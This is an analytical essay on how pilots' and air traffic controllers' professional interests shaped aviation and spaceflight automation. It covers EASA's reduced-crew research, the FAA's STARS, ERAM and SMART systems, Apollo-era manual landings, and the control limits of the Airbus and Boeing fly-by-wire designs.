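The procedure told returning captains to stay out of all decisions for 15 minutes while their sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, wore off. Captains in five crews broke this rule in the medical scenario, and captains in six broke it in the hydraulic one. None of them had been asleep, because the researchers had taken them to a briefing room or a coffee bar. The experiment shows little about groggy captains, but it suggests that few captains will sit and watch an emergency for 15 minutes. First officers said they would worry about waking a captain without good reason.

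*Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of Sleep Inertia" and Task 6* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) describes the second experiment, which did involve sleep. Five crews came to an A320 simulator in Braunschweig at three in the morning, after less than four hours' sleep on average. The captain flew alone while the first officer slept in the cockpit seat. For three crews, air traffic control announced after 67 minutes that the destination had closed. The captain woke the first officer, and an engine caught fire three minutes after the announcement. The other two crews completed the full two and a half hours and faced the same fire 40 minutes later.

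| Average minutes from fire warning to action | First officer just woken (3 crews) | First officer awake for about an hour (2 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle to idle | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Fire button pushed | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| First extinguisher released | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Second extinguisher released | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Warning cleared | 6.1 | 2.3 |

The urgent steps took about the same time in both groups. Most of the gap in the last row, for clearing the warning, comes from one crew that took 11 minutes, and that step is not urgent. But one of the three newly woken first officers judged himself unfit to act, and his captain did both jobs. Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while alone, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The researchers had not allowed them coffee, which they would normally have drunk to stay alert. No crew flew the route with both pilots awake throughout,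 so the experiment cannot separate the effect of being alone from the effect of the early start.

Both samples were very small. Even if all nine Munich crews had performed perfectly, the result would not have ruled out a true failure rate of 28 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Niedermeier and Buch therefore claim only to identify hazards, not to measure how often they would occur.

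### Hazards of leaving one pilot alone

The study drew its benchmark for detecting incapacitation from an older simulation, in which pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was subtly unwell. Zon and Roelen found no instrument that could match a person at detecting the full range of symptoms, which includes sweating, odd inputs and changes in skin colour. A flight attendant could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but that is slower, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

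Zon and Roelen ruled out techniques such as monitoring the heart or brain through electrodes because they expected pilots to reject them. This exclusion probably did not change the result, because they also judged the available heart-rate and brain-activity equipment too inaccurate. It could matter later if intrusive sensors improve faster than cameras do.

Sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes, but some emergencies allow far less time to respond. If a cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people can act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds. A sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask in that time. The lone pilot must also stay strapped in, but healthy pilots need the toilet about every two hours. Some Braunschweig pilots thought this might be harder to manage than fatigue.

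Cross-checking may be the hardest part of a second pilot's job to replace. Software can check predictable actions, such as entering a setting that conflicts with the flight plan, but Zon and Roelen found no substitute for a colleague who questions a decision. One of the lone pilots in Munich chose the wrong diversion airport during the medical emergency, and the crew corrected the mistake only when they went through the decision together.

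### EASA's conclusion and the "smart cockpit"

In June 2025, AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported EASA's conclusion that, with current cockpits as the reference, equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". Some reports went further, including AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025), whose headline greatly overstates what EASA ruled out. The manufacturers want approval for future cockpits, but they had not given the researchers details of the planned systems. Zon and Roelen repeatedly note that they could not estimate how well those systems would work. The manufacturers' case remains unproven, partly because they did not share the relevant evidence.

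Zon and Roelen also applied a demanding standard of proof. EASA defines eMCO as needing an equivalent *overall* level of safety, which would allow better-rested pilots to make up for slower detection of illness. Zon and Roelen mostly went through the second pilot's functions one at a time and asked whether something else could perform each equally well. This test is harder to meet than an overall comparison, and they concluded that equivalence could not be shown in some situations. They had little choice of method, since their data could not show whether eMCO would leave pilots better rested.

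EASA then turned to the "smart cockpit", a set of aids that reduce workload and monitor pilots' alertness, used at first with two pilots on duty. If experience showed a safety benefit, these aids might later support new ways of flying. But EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) lists the smart-cockpit rulemaking as "on hold" at 31 October 2025, without giving a reason. Broader work on AI in aviation has continued. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* described proposed rules for AI and demonstrations of software that helps pilots make decisions. Manufacturers may still be able to get individual aids certified under special conditions, which are requirements written for a new technology. But a long hold on the wider rules could delay the operating experience EASA wants before it reconsiders eMCO.

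### The "Safety Starts with Two" campaign

Pilots' unions, including the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations and the European Cockpit Association, launched a joint campaign in June 2023, according to ALPA's *RCO Update* (2025). The International Transport Workers' Federation, which covers many other transport jobs, has since joined.

The unions argue that a second pilot shares the work, catches mistakes, and brings another person's judgement to emergencies that designers did not foresee. IFALPA's *Reduced Crew Operations* accepts new technology that supports pilots but not technology that replaces them. Fortune's *Airlines pushing one pilot in cockpit passenger jets instead of two* (2022) recalls the Airbus A320 that Chesley Sullenberger and Jeffrey Skiles landed on the Hudson River. That case is good evidence against single-pilot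 operations but much weaker evidence against eMCO, because the emergency came shortly after take-off, when both pilots would still be at the controls.

The unions also object to the motive, and in a joint statement quoted in FLYING's *Single Pilot Ops ‘A Profit-Driven Scheme,’ Pilot Unions Say*, they called single-pilot operations a way to raise profits at the expense of safety. ECA argues that safety tends to suffer when economic gain is the main goal. That is a reason to examine the manufacturers' evidence closely, but the unions have money at stake too. An airline would need a third fewer pilots for a flight if it cut the crew from three to two, and half as many if it cut the crew from four to two or, with single-pilot operations, from two to one. Growth in air travel might make up for the lost jobs, as it might have in the 1950s, but the unions can't count on it.

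*Airline Pilots in the Age of AI* (Harvey, 2026), a global study of pilots' work supported by the pilots' federation, describes AI as an existential threat to pilots. It discusses this threat alongside the damage that the COVID-19 pandemic and recent wars have done to the industry, and argues that airlines need to manage their pilots well. Such a study can help explain why pilots feel insecure, but it cannot establish how many pilots a cockpit needs, and the federation has already taken a side on that question.

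The unions campaign partly through official channels. IFALPA argued for two pilots in a paper to the 2022 assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets global aviation standards. For the 2025 assembly, ICAO (2025) circulated a paper that cited EASA's research and warned that changing the two-pilot rule would take extensive resources. The unions also publicise research that favours their position, as in ALPA's *New Aeromedical Study Raises Critical Safety Concerns Over Proposed Reduced Crew Operations* (2025).

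The unions were formally consulted in the European study. *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) records that IFALPA and ECA attended all three consultation workshops, as did Dassault and the airlines' association, IATA. The discussion was mostly technical. At the second workshop, Juan Carlos Lozano of IFALPA asked the researchers to test a worst case in which the first officer had the minimum legal experience, according to the minutes (Ferraiuolo, 2024, *Second Stakeholder Engagement Workshop*). The experiments were probably easier than he had wanted, because the captain stayed at the controls in Braunschweig and the first officers who diverted alone in Munich were senior.

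Outside pressure had a clearer effect on publicity. In September 2023, three months after the campaign began, EASA asked the researchers to stop updating their own website, and they dropped plans for a LinkedIn account. They also stayed away from public conferences. The final event was closed to the public and drew 28 people, short of its target of at least 50. Ferraiuolo links these decisions to the sensitivity of the subject and mentions growing attention from professional associations and unions. The technical reports were still published in full, and nothing in Ferraiuolo's account suggests that anyone altered their findings.

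### The case for fewer pilots

*The Single Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (2021), from Britain's Aerospace Technology Institute, names economics, demand, training and a projected shortage of pilots as stronger drivers of single-pilot airliners than technology. An airline that cannot hire enough pilots has to cancel flights or fly them with fewer people. Supporters of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), in which one pilot flies during cruise while the other rests, also expect pilots to sleep better in a proper rest area than in a cockpit seat.

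They can also point to weaknesses in the present system. Many pilots surveyed for the European study said they had fallen asleep in the cockpit or seen a colleague do so. Having two pilots on duty therefore does not guarantee that both are alert, and a planned sleep might be safer than an unplanned one. During the quiet hours in Braunschweig, the captains rated their workload as comfortable or lower. Automatic descents and drowsiness alarms would also protect a crew of two, including when both pilots are tired.

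The savings from eMCO conflict with the extra rest it could give pilots. If airlines use it to remove a third pilot, two people must cover a long duty period that three used to share. If they keep today's limits on duty hours, the pilots may be better rested and eMCO is easiest to defend on safety grounds, but Zon and Roelen then expect no economic benefit, only the cost of new equipment and training. They found no sign that regulators planned to relax the limits. The pilots in Munich feared that regulators eventually would, and that a crew who cut short a rest segment might then be unable to reach their destination within legal hours.

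### Evidence or pressure?

The lack of evidence about the manufacturers' systems is enough to explain EASA's decision so far, and a regulator under no pressure from unions would probably have asked for more proof too. People outside the unions also had doubts about eMCO. At the second workshop, Ney Ricardo Moscati, who represented the manufacturer Embraer, asked whether pilots could really sleep on command.

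FlightGlobal's *EASA expects longer timeline to decision on reduced-crew operations in cockpit* reported that, before the study had formally finished, the agency had put off a decision until the end of the decade. The simulator sessions had ended by October 2024, so EASA may already have known the main results, and the delay was not necessarily a retreat under pressure. Dubois, in *EASA-Commissioned Report Renews Single-Pilot Operations Debate*, saw a change of heart, whereas EASA said that the outcome matched its expectations.

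Pilots may also have affected the decision indirectly, by limiting the amount of evidence. Fischer and colleagues wanted ten crews but recruited only five in ten months. They blame the location, the early start and the lack of pay, and add that the topic was "politically sensitive". Pilots' unions had forwarded the invitation to their members, so there is no sign of an organised boycott. Still, when those who want change have to prove their case, each pilot who declines to take part makes that harder.

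A larger simulator experiment could settle much of the safety question. Researchers would pay crews and randomly assign them to fly the same night flights with either two pilots on duty or one pilot and the new aids. Unions and manufacturers would agree in advance on what counted as a pass. The study could compare uncorrected errors and the time taken to notice a sick pilot, though it couldn't measure accident rates directly. If the aids did as well as a second pilot and the unions kept their position, safety would no longer convincingly explain it.

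The effect of job security on pilots' safety judgements can be tested separately. Kranich, Sen and Pötters (2026), in *Pilot Acceptance of Reduced Crew Operations in Commercial Aviation*, surveyed active, former and prospective pilots about trust in automation, perceived safety and worries about their jobs. A follow-up could describe the same aircraft to everyone but tell a randomly chosen half that the airline had guaranteed its pilots' jobs and duty limits. If the guarantee made pilots rate the aircraft as safer, their safety judgements would partly reflect their interests.

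Neither test would show whether unions had influenced the regulator. The best evidence on that question would come from countries where pilots' unions are weak. If regulators there approved the same aircraft on the same data while EASA refused, union pressure would become a more likely explanation for the refusal, though those regulators might also be less independent of their airlines.

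## What happened when air traffic controllers were left out of design, and when they were brought in

Air traffic controllers have argued with their employer about the equipment itself, whereas pilots' unions fought over how many people a cockpit needed. In the United States, the FAA employs most civilian controllers and buys their screens and software. Controllers are federal employees and cannot legally strike, so their union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), relies on agreements with the FAA, on Congress, and on its members' role in testing new systems. Two public auditors closely followed the FAA's projects to replace this equipment: the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Transportation (DOT), and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress.

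### STARS, a system bought off the shelf

The FAA was in a hurry to replace the equipment in the radar rooms that handle traffic within about 50 nautical miles of an airport. The equipment was wearing out, and the agency had cancelled an earlier replacement in 1994. In September 1996 it hired Raytheon to install the Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System (STARS) at 172 facilities for $940 million, starting with Boston in December 1998 and finishing in February 2005.

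Controllers had a strong role at first, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Federal Aviation Administration's Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System (STARS)* (1997). A NATCA member led the group that drew up the requirements, and controllers took part in the process that selected Raytheon. But for the next year union representatives could only advise, and the FAA did not ask controllers from a range of facilities to try the system until the autumn of 1997.

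FAA engineers estimated that development and testing would take 32 months, but the schedule allowed 25. In February 1995, the project's plan for human factors, the study of how people work with machines, stated that there was no time for any human factors design. The FAA also wanted a commercial product with few changes, and Raytheon offered one it had developed for controllers in other countries, where the traffic and airspace were different.

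When American controllers saw STARS, they objected to specific features. Its information windows had opaque backgrounds, which could hide an aircraft. Controllers could turn knobs on the old workstation while watching the radar picture, but STARS used menus, and changing the brightness took four keystrokes and a trackball. STARS also showed where each aircraft had been with widely spaced dots instead of the tail drawn by the old display. Maintenance technicians, who had their own union, found that the main system and its backup displayed alarms differently, which could confuse them in an emergency.

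The dispute over writing space helps explain why a role in drafting the requirements was not enough. The contract required a shelf with room for two pads of paper. Raytheon's shelf had that room only if the controller moved the keyboard and trackball to an awkward position. The FAA had kept the requirements general so that companies could offer existing products, and a product could meet them all and still be hard to use.

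Some complaints probably came more from habit. Controllers were used to an alphabetical keyboard, and STARS came with one laid out like a personal computer's. Training could solve that problem, but not the problem of opaque windows blocking controllers' view.

### The redesign and its cost

In 1997 the FAA, Raytheon and the two unions formed a team, which listed 98 changes for controllers and 52 for technicians. Some looked cheap. For example, the FAA had an estimate that making the windows transparent would cost $1 million and take two months. But Raytheon had tightly combined the code that drew the screen with the code that calculated aircraft positions, and GAO's *National Airspace System* (2002) explains that the company had to separate the two. Raytheon had expected to write 119,000 lines of new code, but by February 1999 the estimate had grown to 370,000, according to the DOT Office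 of Inspector General's *Air Traffic Control Modernization* (1999).

The FAA then introduced STARS in stages. El Paso and Syracuse received new displays that ran on the old computers. Philadelphia commissioned the full system in June 2003, four and a half years after the date originally set for Boston. The official estimates changed three times.

| Date of estimate | FAA facilities | First site | Last site | Development cost |
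|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1996 | 172 | 1998 | 2005 | $0.94 billion |
| October 1999 | 188 | 2002 | 2008 | $1.40 billion |
| March 2002 | 74 | 2002 | 2005 | $1.33 billion |
| April 2004 | 50 | 2003 | 2008 | $1.46 billion |

The last estimate was about $500 million higher than the first and covered 122 fewer facilities. The FAA also spent about $90.5 million on interim equipment while it waited. In 2013 it was still planning to install STARS at 11 large facilities, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Acquisition Strategy for Terminal Modernization Is at Risk for Cost Increases*.

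FAA officials estimated that leaving controllers and technicians out of the design phase had contributed to $500 million in extra cost and a three-year delay. Treating the full $500 million as the cost of excluding them can overstate the unions' case, because GAO's *Air Traffic Control* links the same cost and delay to the compressed schedule, and the sum is roughly the whole increase in the budget. A narrower estimate comes from September 1998, when the FAA thought it might need another $293.9 million, including over $190 million for changes to the interface. The FAA would have had to spend some of that money even if it had asked for the changes in 1995, though early changes usually cost less. Raytheon had also missed a software deadline in September 1997, before the redesign began, partly because it was slow to hire programmers.

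### ERAM's failures in Salt Lake City and Seattle

En Route Automation Modernization (ERAM) is the equivalent system for high-altitude aircraft, which controllers handle from 20 regional centres. The FAA gave Lockheed Martin the contract in 2002, budgeted $2.1 billion, and planned to have every centre using ERAM by the end of 2010.

At the first two centres, Salt Lake City and Seattle, ERAM attached flight data to the wrong aircraft, displayed aircraft that did not exist, and made errors when one controller handed a flight to another. Controllers had to retype flight information by hand, which took their attention off the traffic. In March 2010 the FAA stopped issuing new software so it could concentrate on repairs. Both centres had critical failures that autumn, and Seattle temporarily went back to the old system.

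The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in Program and Contract Management Contribute to ERAM Delays* (2012) attributes the delays to an unrealistic schedule, laboratory tests that could not reproduce real conditions, and managers who ignored an unusually high number of problem reports and were slow to tell their superiors. It does not list the exclusion of controllers among the main causes, so ERAM is better evidence of the effects of bringing a union into a failing project than of leaving one out.

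In early 2011 an independent assessment team identified 17 hazards and concluded that ERAM was not ready for other centres, but the FAA declared it ready. The agency and NATCA then set up joint working groups, which called for a halt, and the FAA cancelled plans to start using ERAM at three more centres that April. The two sides agreed on a definition of ERAM's "core functionality" and a plan to address 117 issues before expansion resumed. In June the FAA added $330 million to the budget and moved completion to 2014.

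The failures continued. Salt Lake City lost ERAM for several hours in November 2011. While testing the repair, engineers found another defect, which had been in the software for at least a year and could have caused critical failures at new centres. Seattle had two more failures in the spring of 2012. But by August 2013, 16 of the 20 centres were using ERAM at least part of the time, and the FAA finished deployment in March 2015, as the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Security Controls Are Insufficient for Its En Route Automation Modernization Program* (2017) records. That was just over four years late. The Office of Inspector General later counted seven failures from 2014 onwards, two of which seriously disrupted air traffic.

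### Did the union improve the systems?

Two smaller disputes that never became crises provide the best evidence that early involvement helps. In 1996, the year of the STARS contract, the FAA and NATCA signed agreements on Display System Replacement, a $1 billion project to give the high-altitude centres new displays. The FAA had to scientifically evaluate the interface, and a working group that included controllers settled disagreements nationally. By March 1999 the contractor had delivered displays to 17 of the 20 centres and the project was on schedule. The DOT Office of Inspector General believed the agreements had sped it up.

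The FAA also involved controllers and technicians from the start of ASDE-X, a system that tracks aircraft and vehicles on the ground at airports. Its cost rose about 20 per cent, from $424 million to $510 million, and the first site opened only five months late.

Neither project shows how much difference involving controllers made, because each had other advantages. Much of the software for the new displays was left over from the programme that failed in 1994, and GAO gives part of the credit for ASDE-X to managers with strong technical knowledge. Still, both projects avoided the late redesign that made STARS so expensive, and the FAA probably could not have found the problem with the writing shelf without having someone try it.

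It is less clear that every change the controllers wanted made STARS safer. In 1994, MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the FAA, had recommended that the agency collect objective data to check controller teams' opinions. For example, the FAA could have measured how long controllers looked away from the screen with each design. The Inspector General criticised the FAA in 1997 for not considering MITRE's advice.

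The Department of Defense, whose controllers have no union, bought STARS jointly with the FAA and chose to take it with very few of the changes that FAA controllers and technicians had requested. This suggests that some of the changes were not essential, at least for military traffic. But military airfields are generally less busy than major civil airports, so features that were tolerable at a military airfield might be dangerous at a major civil airport.

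### Did the union have a veto?

NATCA came closest to a veto during the STARS redesign. In March 1998 the Inspector General urged the FAA to set "exit criteria", rules for deciding when the interface was good enough. The FAA agreed to resolve the unions' concerns about the first version but set no such criteria. That December, NATCA controllers checked Raytheon's work, found that 7 of the 98 problems remained, and identified 10 new ones. The FAA acknowledged that the system might meet the contract and still not be acceptable to controllers. In practice, the controllers' approval had become a condition for going ahead, although the contract didn't require it.

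This was largely the FAA's own doing. Users can always suggest another improvement, and someone has to weigh each one against its cost. The Inspector General wanted the FAA to make one person responsible for those decisions and to wait for the military's tests before paying for more changes. The Inspector General also wanted more national agreements with the unions, partly to avoid negotiating the same issues again at each facility, and did not recommend giving the unions a smaller role.

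NATCA clearly had no veto over ERAM. Controllers at some centres wanted to be able to shift blocks of airspace between them as weather and traffic changed. The FAA had listed this as a requirement but reclassified it as an "enhancement" and postponed it because of the cost. Controllers also complained, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Has Made Progress Fielding ERAM* (2013), that the agency was rushing to meet its schedule, but the FAA went on installing the system.

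NATCA's members got the halt they wanted in 2011. The FAA also agreed to keep a separate backup system, built differently from ERAM so that one software fault would not disable both. The independent assessors had raised both concerns too, which is consistent with the FAA responding to evidence. But their warning had not been enough on its own, since the agency had at first declared ERAM ready despite it. The working groups may have made the warning harder to ignore. Late software had also forced the FAA to postpone some of its plans, so the union was not solely responsible for the halt.

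The list of 117 issues probably helped both sides. Controllers knew which faults the FAA had promised to address, and the FAA knew what it had to do before it could expand the rollout. In 1999, the STARS team had no similar way to tell when its work would be finished.

### AI planning tools and NATCA's position in 2026

The FAA is modernising again, under a programme the Trump administration calls the Brand New Air Traffic Control System. Congress has approved $12.5 billion for it, and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has estimated that a further software phase would cost about $12 billion, according to Particle News. In testimony to Congress in March, the DOT Office of Inspector General (2026) listed oversight of large modernisation projects among the department's main challenges.

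The most prominent AI tool in the programme is Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART). In June the FAA gave the start-up Air Space Intelligence a 12-year, $875 million contract, as Reuters' *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* (2026) reported. SMART combines 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, according to General Aviation News' *FAA Launches New AI Air Traffic Control Tool* (2026). It predicts where traffic will exceed capacity, so planners can make small changes to departure times or routes before a bottleneck forms. The FAA began using it for three Washington-area airports on 21 September and plans to use it fully nationwide by the end of 2028.

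Like STARS, SMART is based on a commercial product developed for other users, in this case airline dispatchers. Sceptics quoted in OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) doubt that it can scale to the whole country. It also went into use only three months after the contract award. SMART is probably less risky than STARS was, because a bad forecast would mostly cause delays, while an aircraft hidden from a controller could cause a collision.

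NATCA's president, Nick Daniels, has said that SMART is for planning ahead and that human controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. FAA officials similarly say that the tool will not replace controllers, who can "choose to heed or ignore" its recommendations, according to a New York Times report quoted by Willis (2026) in *Panic as Trump admin rolls out 'actually insane' flight tool*. Daniels's statement shows which part of the work the union regards as its jurisdiction, though it stops short of endorsing the tool.

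SMART does not threaten that jurisdiction, so NATCA's response to it is weak evidence of how the union would treat a more capable system, such as software that itself gave pilots instructions to keep aircraft apart.

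## How pilots' idea of flying shaped the controls they were given

Controllers got most of their changes to STARS after the FAA had bought it. Pilots usually influence their equipment much earlier, because engineers need them to fly the prototype, rate it and suggest changes, and because airlines and air forces listen to their own pilots when they buy. Pilots' beliefs about what flying is can therefore become design requirements.

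David Mindell, in *Human and Machine in the History of Spaceflight*, notes that test pilots spent much of their time judging "flying qualities", meaning how well an aircraft suits the person at the controls. Their opinions were part of the research data. Since 1969, engineers have often recorded these opinions on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 for an excellent aircraft to 10 for an uncontrollable one. A rating depends both on the aircraft and on what the pilot thinks a pilot should have to do.

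In the 1950s American test pilots had reason to worry about their future, because the Air Force was building ballistic missiles that needed no crew, and a different group of engineers, trained in guidance and computing, was in charge of them. In 1960 a writer in the proceedings of the test pilots' society complained of a "concentrated effort to design man out of the cockpit". Another member had predicted that such missiles would be a passing phase and that people would soon pilot the rockets.

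### The Mercury astronauts' window and controls

In April 1959, NASA recruited its first seven astronauts from these test pilots, for a capsule that could fly its whole mission automatically. Other pilots called the astronauts "spam in a can", according to the National Space Society's *Book Review* of Mindell's *Digital Apollo*. The review in Strategic Studies Quarterly says Mindell describes two views of the pilot, as a "chauffeur" who merely guides the craft or as an "airman" who controls it and is involved in the experience of flight.

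The seven astronauts were test subjects first. They rode a centrifuge at up to 16 g, sometimes while working the controls in a simulated re-entry. They were also advisers, each with a specialty. John Glenn took the cockpit layout and Virgil Grissom the attitude controls, which set the direction a spacecraft points. *Seven Astronauts-In-Training*, from NASA's history of the project, credits these assignments with some direct effect on the redesign of the cockpit, pressure suit, hatch and window. The same history calls the men "astronaut-consumers" in describing their factory visits. They were famous before any of them had flown in space, which probably made their requests harder to refuse.

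The first capsule design had two small portholes and a periscope. *NASA astronauts avoided turning SpaceX's Crew Dragon into 'Bob & Doug's excellent machine'* repeats a story from Tom Wolfe's *The Right Stuff* that the astronauts insisted on a proper window. Alan Shepard flew without one in May 1961, but Grissom had one two months later. Whatever the astronauts' motives, they were right about the engineering, because the window proved a more versatile and reliable guide to the capsule's attitude than the periscope or the instruments.

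Manual control also proved useful. Glenn took over in February 1962 when a thruster problem upset the automatic system, and Gordon Cooper lined up his capsule for re-entry by hand in May 1963 after an electrical fault. Pilots also made mistakes. In May 1962, Scott Carpenter used too much fuel, fired his braking rockets late with the capsule pointing the wrong way, and landed about 250 nautical miles off target. Even so, an independent set of controls protected pilots against failures of early automation. A later NASA paper argues more generally that good manual control helps a spacecraft cope with equipment failures, such as the loss of a thruster.

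### Six Moon landings by hand

Pilots then asked for more control. Neil Armstrong and his colleagues ran simulations in which a pilot steered a multistage rocket from the launchpad, and in 1960 they recommended investigating the idea for the Saturn rockets, which later carried Apollo. The rocket engineers, who had always used automatic guidance, prevailed, and Mindell accepts that they had a good technical argument. Computers flew the launch, the journey to the Moon and the re-entry. The astronauts kept control of docking and shared control of the lunar landing with a computer.

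They also kept the title "pilot". NASA first called the three crew positions pilot, co-pilot and systems engineer, but changed them to commander, command module pilot and lunar module pilot, though the lunar module pilot would fly the lander only as a backup. The crews' representatives had formal power over the cockpit. According to a NASA report on Apollo's cockpits, a flight-crew-support organisation had primary responsibility for what the displays and controls should do, while a separate engineering organisation developed the hardware.

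The lander's computer offered three programs for the last part of the descent, which Ragsdale (2019), in *Apollo Lunar Landing GN&C Lessons Learned*, describes.

| Program | Sideways and forward movement | Descent | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| P65 | Computer | Computer, at 3 feet per second | No crew landed with it |
| P66 | Commander tilts the craft with a joystick | Computer holds the rate the commander selects | All six crews landed with it |
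| P67 | Commander | Commander works the throttle | NASA dropped it before Apollo 11 because the workload was too high |

Even in P66, the commander's joystick sent commands to software, which fired the thrusters, so he depended on the computer throughout.

Apollo 11 is the best argument for this arrangement. The lander was about four miles off course, and its computer could not detect boulders. Armstrong took over at 410 feet. According to an estimate in a NASA analysis, he landed about 1,100 feet beyond and 400 feet to one side of where the automatic descent would have ended. Ragsdale believes the craft would probably have crashed under P65, the automatic landing program. Nobody can test that, but the area was rough and Armstrong could see it.

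However, commanders could sometimes choose a landing site without flying by hand. In the preceding phase, P64, the commander could move the target by tilting the joystick, and the computer would fly towards the new spot. Alarms from the overloaded computer had taken the attention of Armstrong's crew, so he made only one such adjustment, by accident. No later mission had a large navigation error, and Apollo 12 descended towards the exact crater it was aiming for. All the later commanders took over anyway, usually at around 500 feet.

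The Apollo commanders had practical reasons for taking manual control in all six moon landings. A hazard might become visible only near the ground, and Apollo 12 almost backed into a crater. P66, the landing program they used, also left the hardest continuous task, balancing the throttle, to the computer. But taking control every time is also what one would expect from men who regarded the landing as the pilot's part of the mission. HuffPost's *Peculiar Books Reviewed*, in its review of *Digital Apollo*, reasonably describes manual control as both a matter of professional dignity and a technical philosophy.

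NASA presented the Apollo 11 landing as a skilled pilot's victory over fallible automation, a story that served its interests. Ragsdale notes, however, that the computer alarms during the landing did not affect the automatic guidance. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which had designed the computer, pointed out that the crew had left on equipment that was overloading it.

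The pilots redirected the automation and probably improved it. The MIT laboratory had built guidance computers for missiles but never one with an interface for a human user. The astronauts' role forced it to design such an interface, and the resulting system combined a steady automatic throttle with the pilot's view of the ground. This change had few drawbacks, since the automatic option remained available. Mission notes by Eyles show that a later version of P66 had its own automatic setting.

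The practice of landing the Space Shuttle manually is harder to defend. The Shuttle had an automatic landing system, but no crew used it to touch down in any of the 135 flights. On the third flight, in 1982, the crew left the system on until about 125 feet, then switched to manual control and set off a severe oscillation. Automatic landing was decades old by then. Schultz and Clark recount that George Holloman's aircraft flew a circuit and landed in 1937 without his touching the controls. In November 1988 the Soviet shuttle Buran landed with nobody on board.

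NASA had reason to be cautious, because the Shuttle was a glider with only one attempt at each landing. But the Shuttle also could not fly without a pilot, so fully testing its automatic landing system meant risking a crew. Mindell interprets the Shuttle's piloted design as a victory for pilots who had lost the argument over the Saturn. Pilots' professional identity probably slowed automation, since the system stayed unproven for thirty years while another country showed that a similar craft could land itself.

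### Why Soviet cosmonauts had less to do

Ponomareva, a former cosmonaut candidate, states in *The Human Factor in Space Exploration* (1998) that the American Mercury programme and Vostok, the first Soviet crewed spacecraft, started from the same premises about the human role. Both craft were fully automatic and first flew without people. But Mercury's panel had 56 switches and Vostok's had four, according to Gerovitch's *Human-Machine Issues in the Soviet Space Program*. The only things a cosmonaut could do by hand in an emergency were point the craft and fire the braking rocket.

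Gerovitch examines the usual explanations and finds each of them incomplete:

- Soviet rockets could lift 4.5 tons, against less than two for the American ones, so designers could afford duplicate automatic systems. That does not explain why they spent the weight on duplicates instead of better manual controls.
- Cosmonauts blamed "artillerymen", rocket engineers who had never worked with pilots. Yet the chief designer, Sergei Korolev, had built and tested gliders, and two of his deputies had designed aircraft.
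- Officials doubted that a person could function in orbit. But the leading physician wanted Yuri Gagarin to do more on the first flight, while Korolev wanted him to touch nothing.

He also gives a military reason for the automation. In 1958 Korolev's designers were competing with colleagues who wanted to build a reconnaissance satellite. Konstantin Feoktistov won approval for a crewed craft by promising that it could also fly empty and take photographs, so it had to be automatic. The engineers then looked for something the cosmonaut could do. They locked Gagarin's manual controls with a combination and sealed the code in an envelope, but two people privately told him the code before launch.

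The largest difference was who had power over the design. The Soviet Union had no equivalent of NASA. Korolev's bureau designed the spacecraft and influenced everything from crew selection to flight control, while the Air Force trained the cosmonauts under a separate chain of command. The first cosmonauts were young fighter pilots with modest experience, whereas NASA had chosen seasoned test pilots whose job had always included criticising designs. Cosmonauts complained that aircraft makers regularly consulted pilots but spacecraft designers did not.

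Gerovitch's *Construction of the Soviet Cosmonaut* explains that American and Soviet crews both asked for manual control over the backup parachute. Only the Americans got it. The two groups seem to have had much the same idea of a pilot's job, so their standing with the designers better explains the different outcomes.

The cosmonauts' weak position became dangerous on Voskhod 2 in March 1965. Designers had moved the optical sight and hand controller to the left of the seats to make room for other equipment. When the automatic system failed before re-entry, Pavel Beliaev had to take off his helmet and lie across both seats to use them, while Alexei Leonov held him by the torso to keep him from floating away. Getting back into their seats delayed them by 30 to 40 seconds, and they landed in a forest, where they spent two nights. Investigators first criticised both the cabin design and the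 crew, then dropped both criticisms as part of a bargain.

Nikolai Kamanin, the general in charge of the cosmonauts, wrote in his diary that excessive automation had put the Soviet Union two or three years behind in the race to the Moon. He was not neutral, since the Air Force wanted its pilots to matter. The engineers had real successes, including fully automatic docking, but their occupational identity influenced them too. They saw the automatic system as the spacecraft's real control system and the cosmonaut as a possible source of error. As a result, the manual backup on Voskhod 2 was much worse than it needed to be.

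Cosmonauts had more to do on the next spacecraft, Soyuz, but they mostly monitored equipment and dealt with faults. Korolev's successor, Vasilii Mishin, answered their complaints by training his own engineers to fly. After a fight, he and the Air Force agreed that a crew would typically consist of a military commander, a civilian engineer and a researcher.

### Airbus limits and Boeing's pilot authority

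Apollo's joystick was an early form of digital fly-by-wire, in which a computer turns the pilot's movements into commands for the craft. Hack the Moon's *F-8 Digital Fly-By-Wire Cockpit* contrasts it with the cables and pulleys of older aircraft. NASA put an Apollo computer in an F-8 fighter in 1972. Airbus brought the technology to airliners with the A320 in 1988, and Boeing followed with the 777 in 1995. Because a computer now relayed the pilot's commands, designers had to decide whether software should ever block one.

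In January 1992, Reuters ran the headline "Move to automated cockpits pits pilots against technology", a source Mindell drew on in *Digital Apollo*. The two manufacturers took different approaches to automation.

| | Airbus A320 | Boeing 777 |
|---|---|---|
| Steep turn | Bank stops at 67 degrees | Beyond 35 degrees the wheel pushes back, but the pilot can push harder |
| Stall | Software keeps the wing below the stalling angle, even with the stick fully back | The column gets heavier and shakes, but the pilot can still stall the aircraft |
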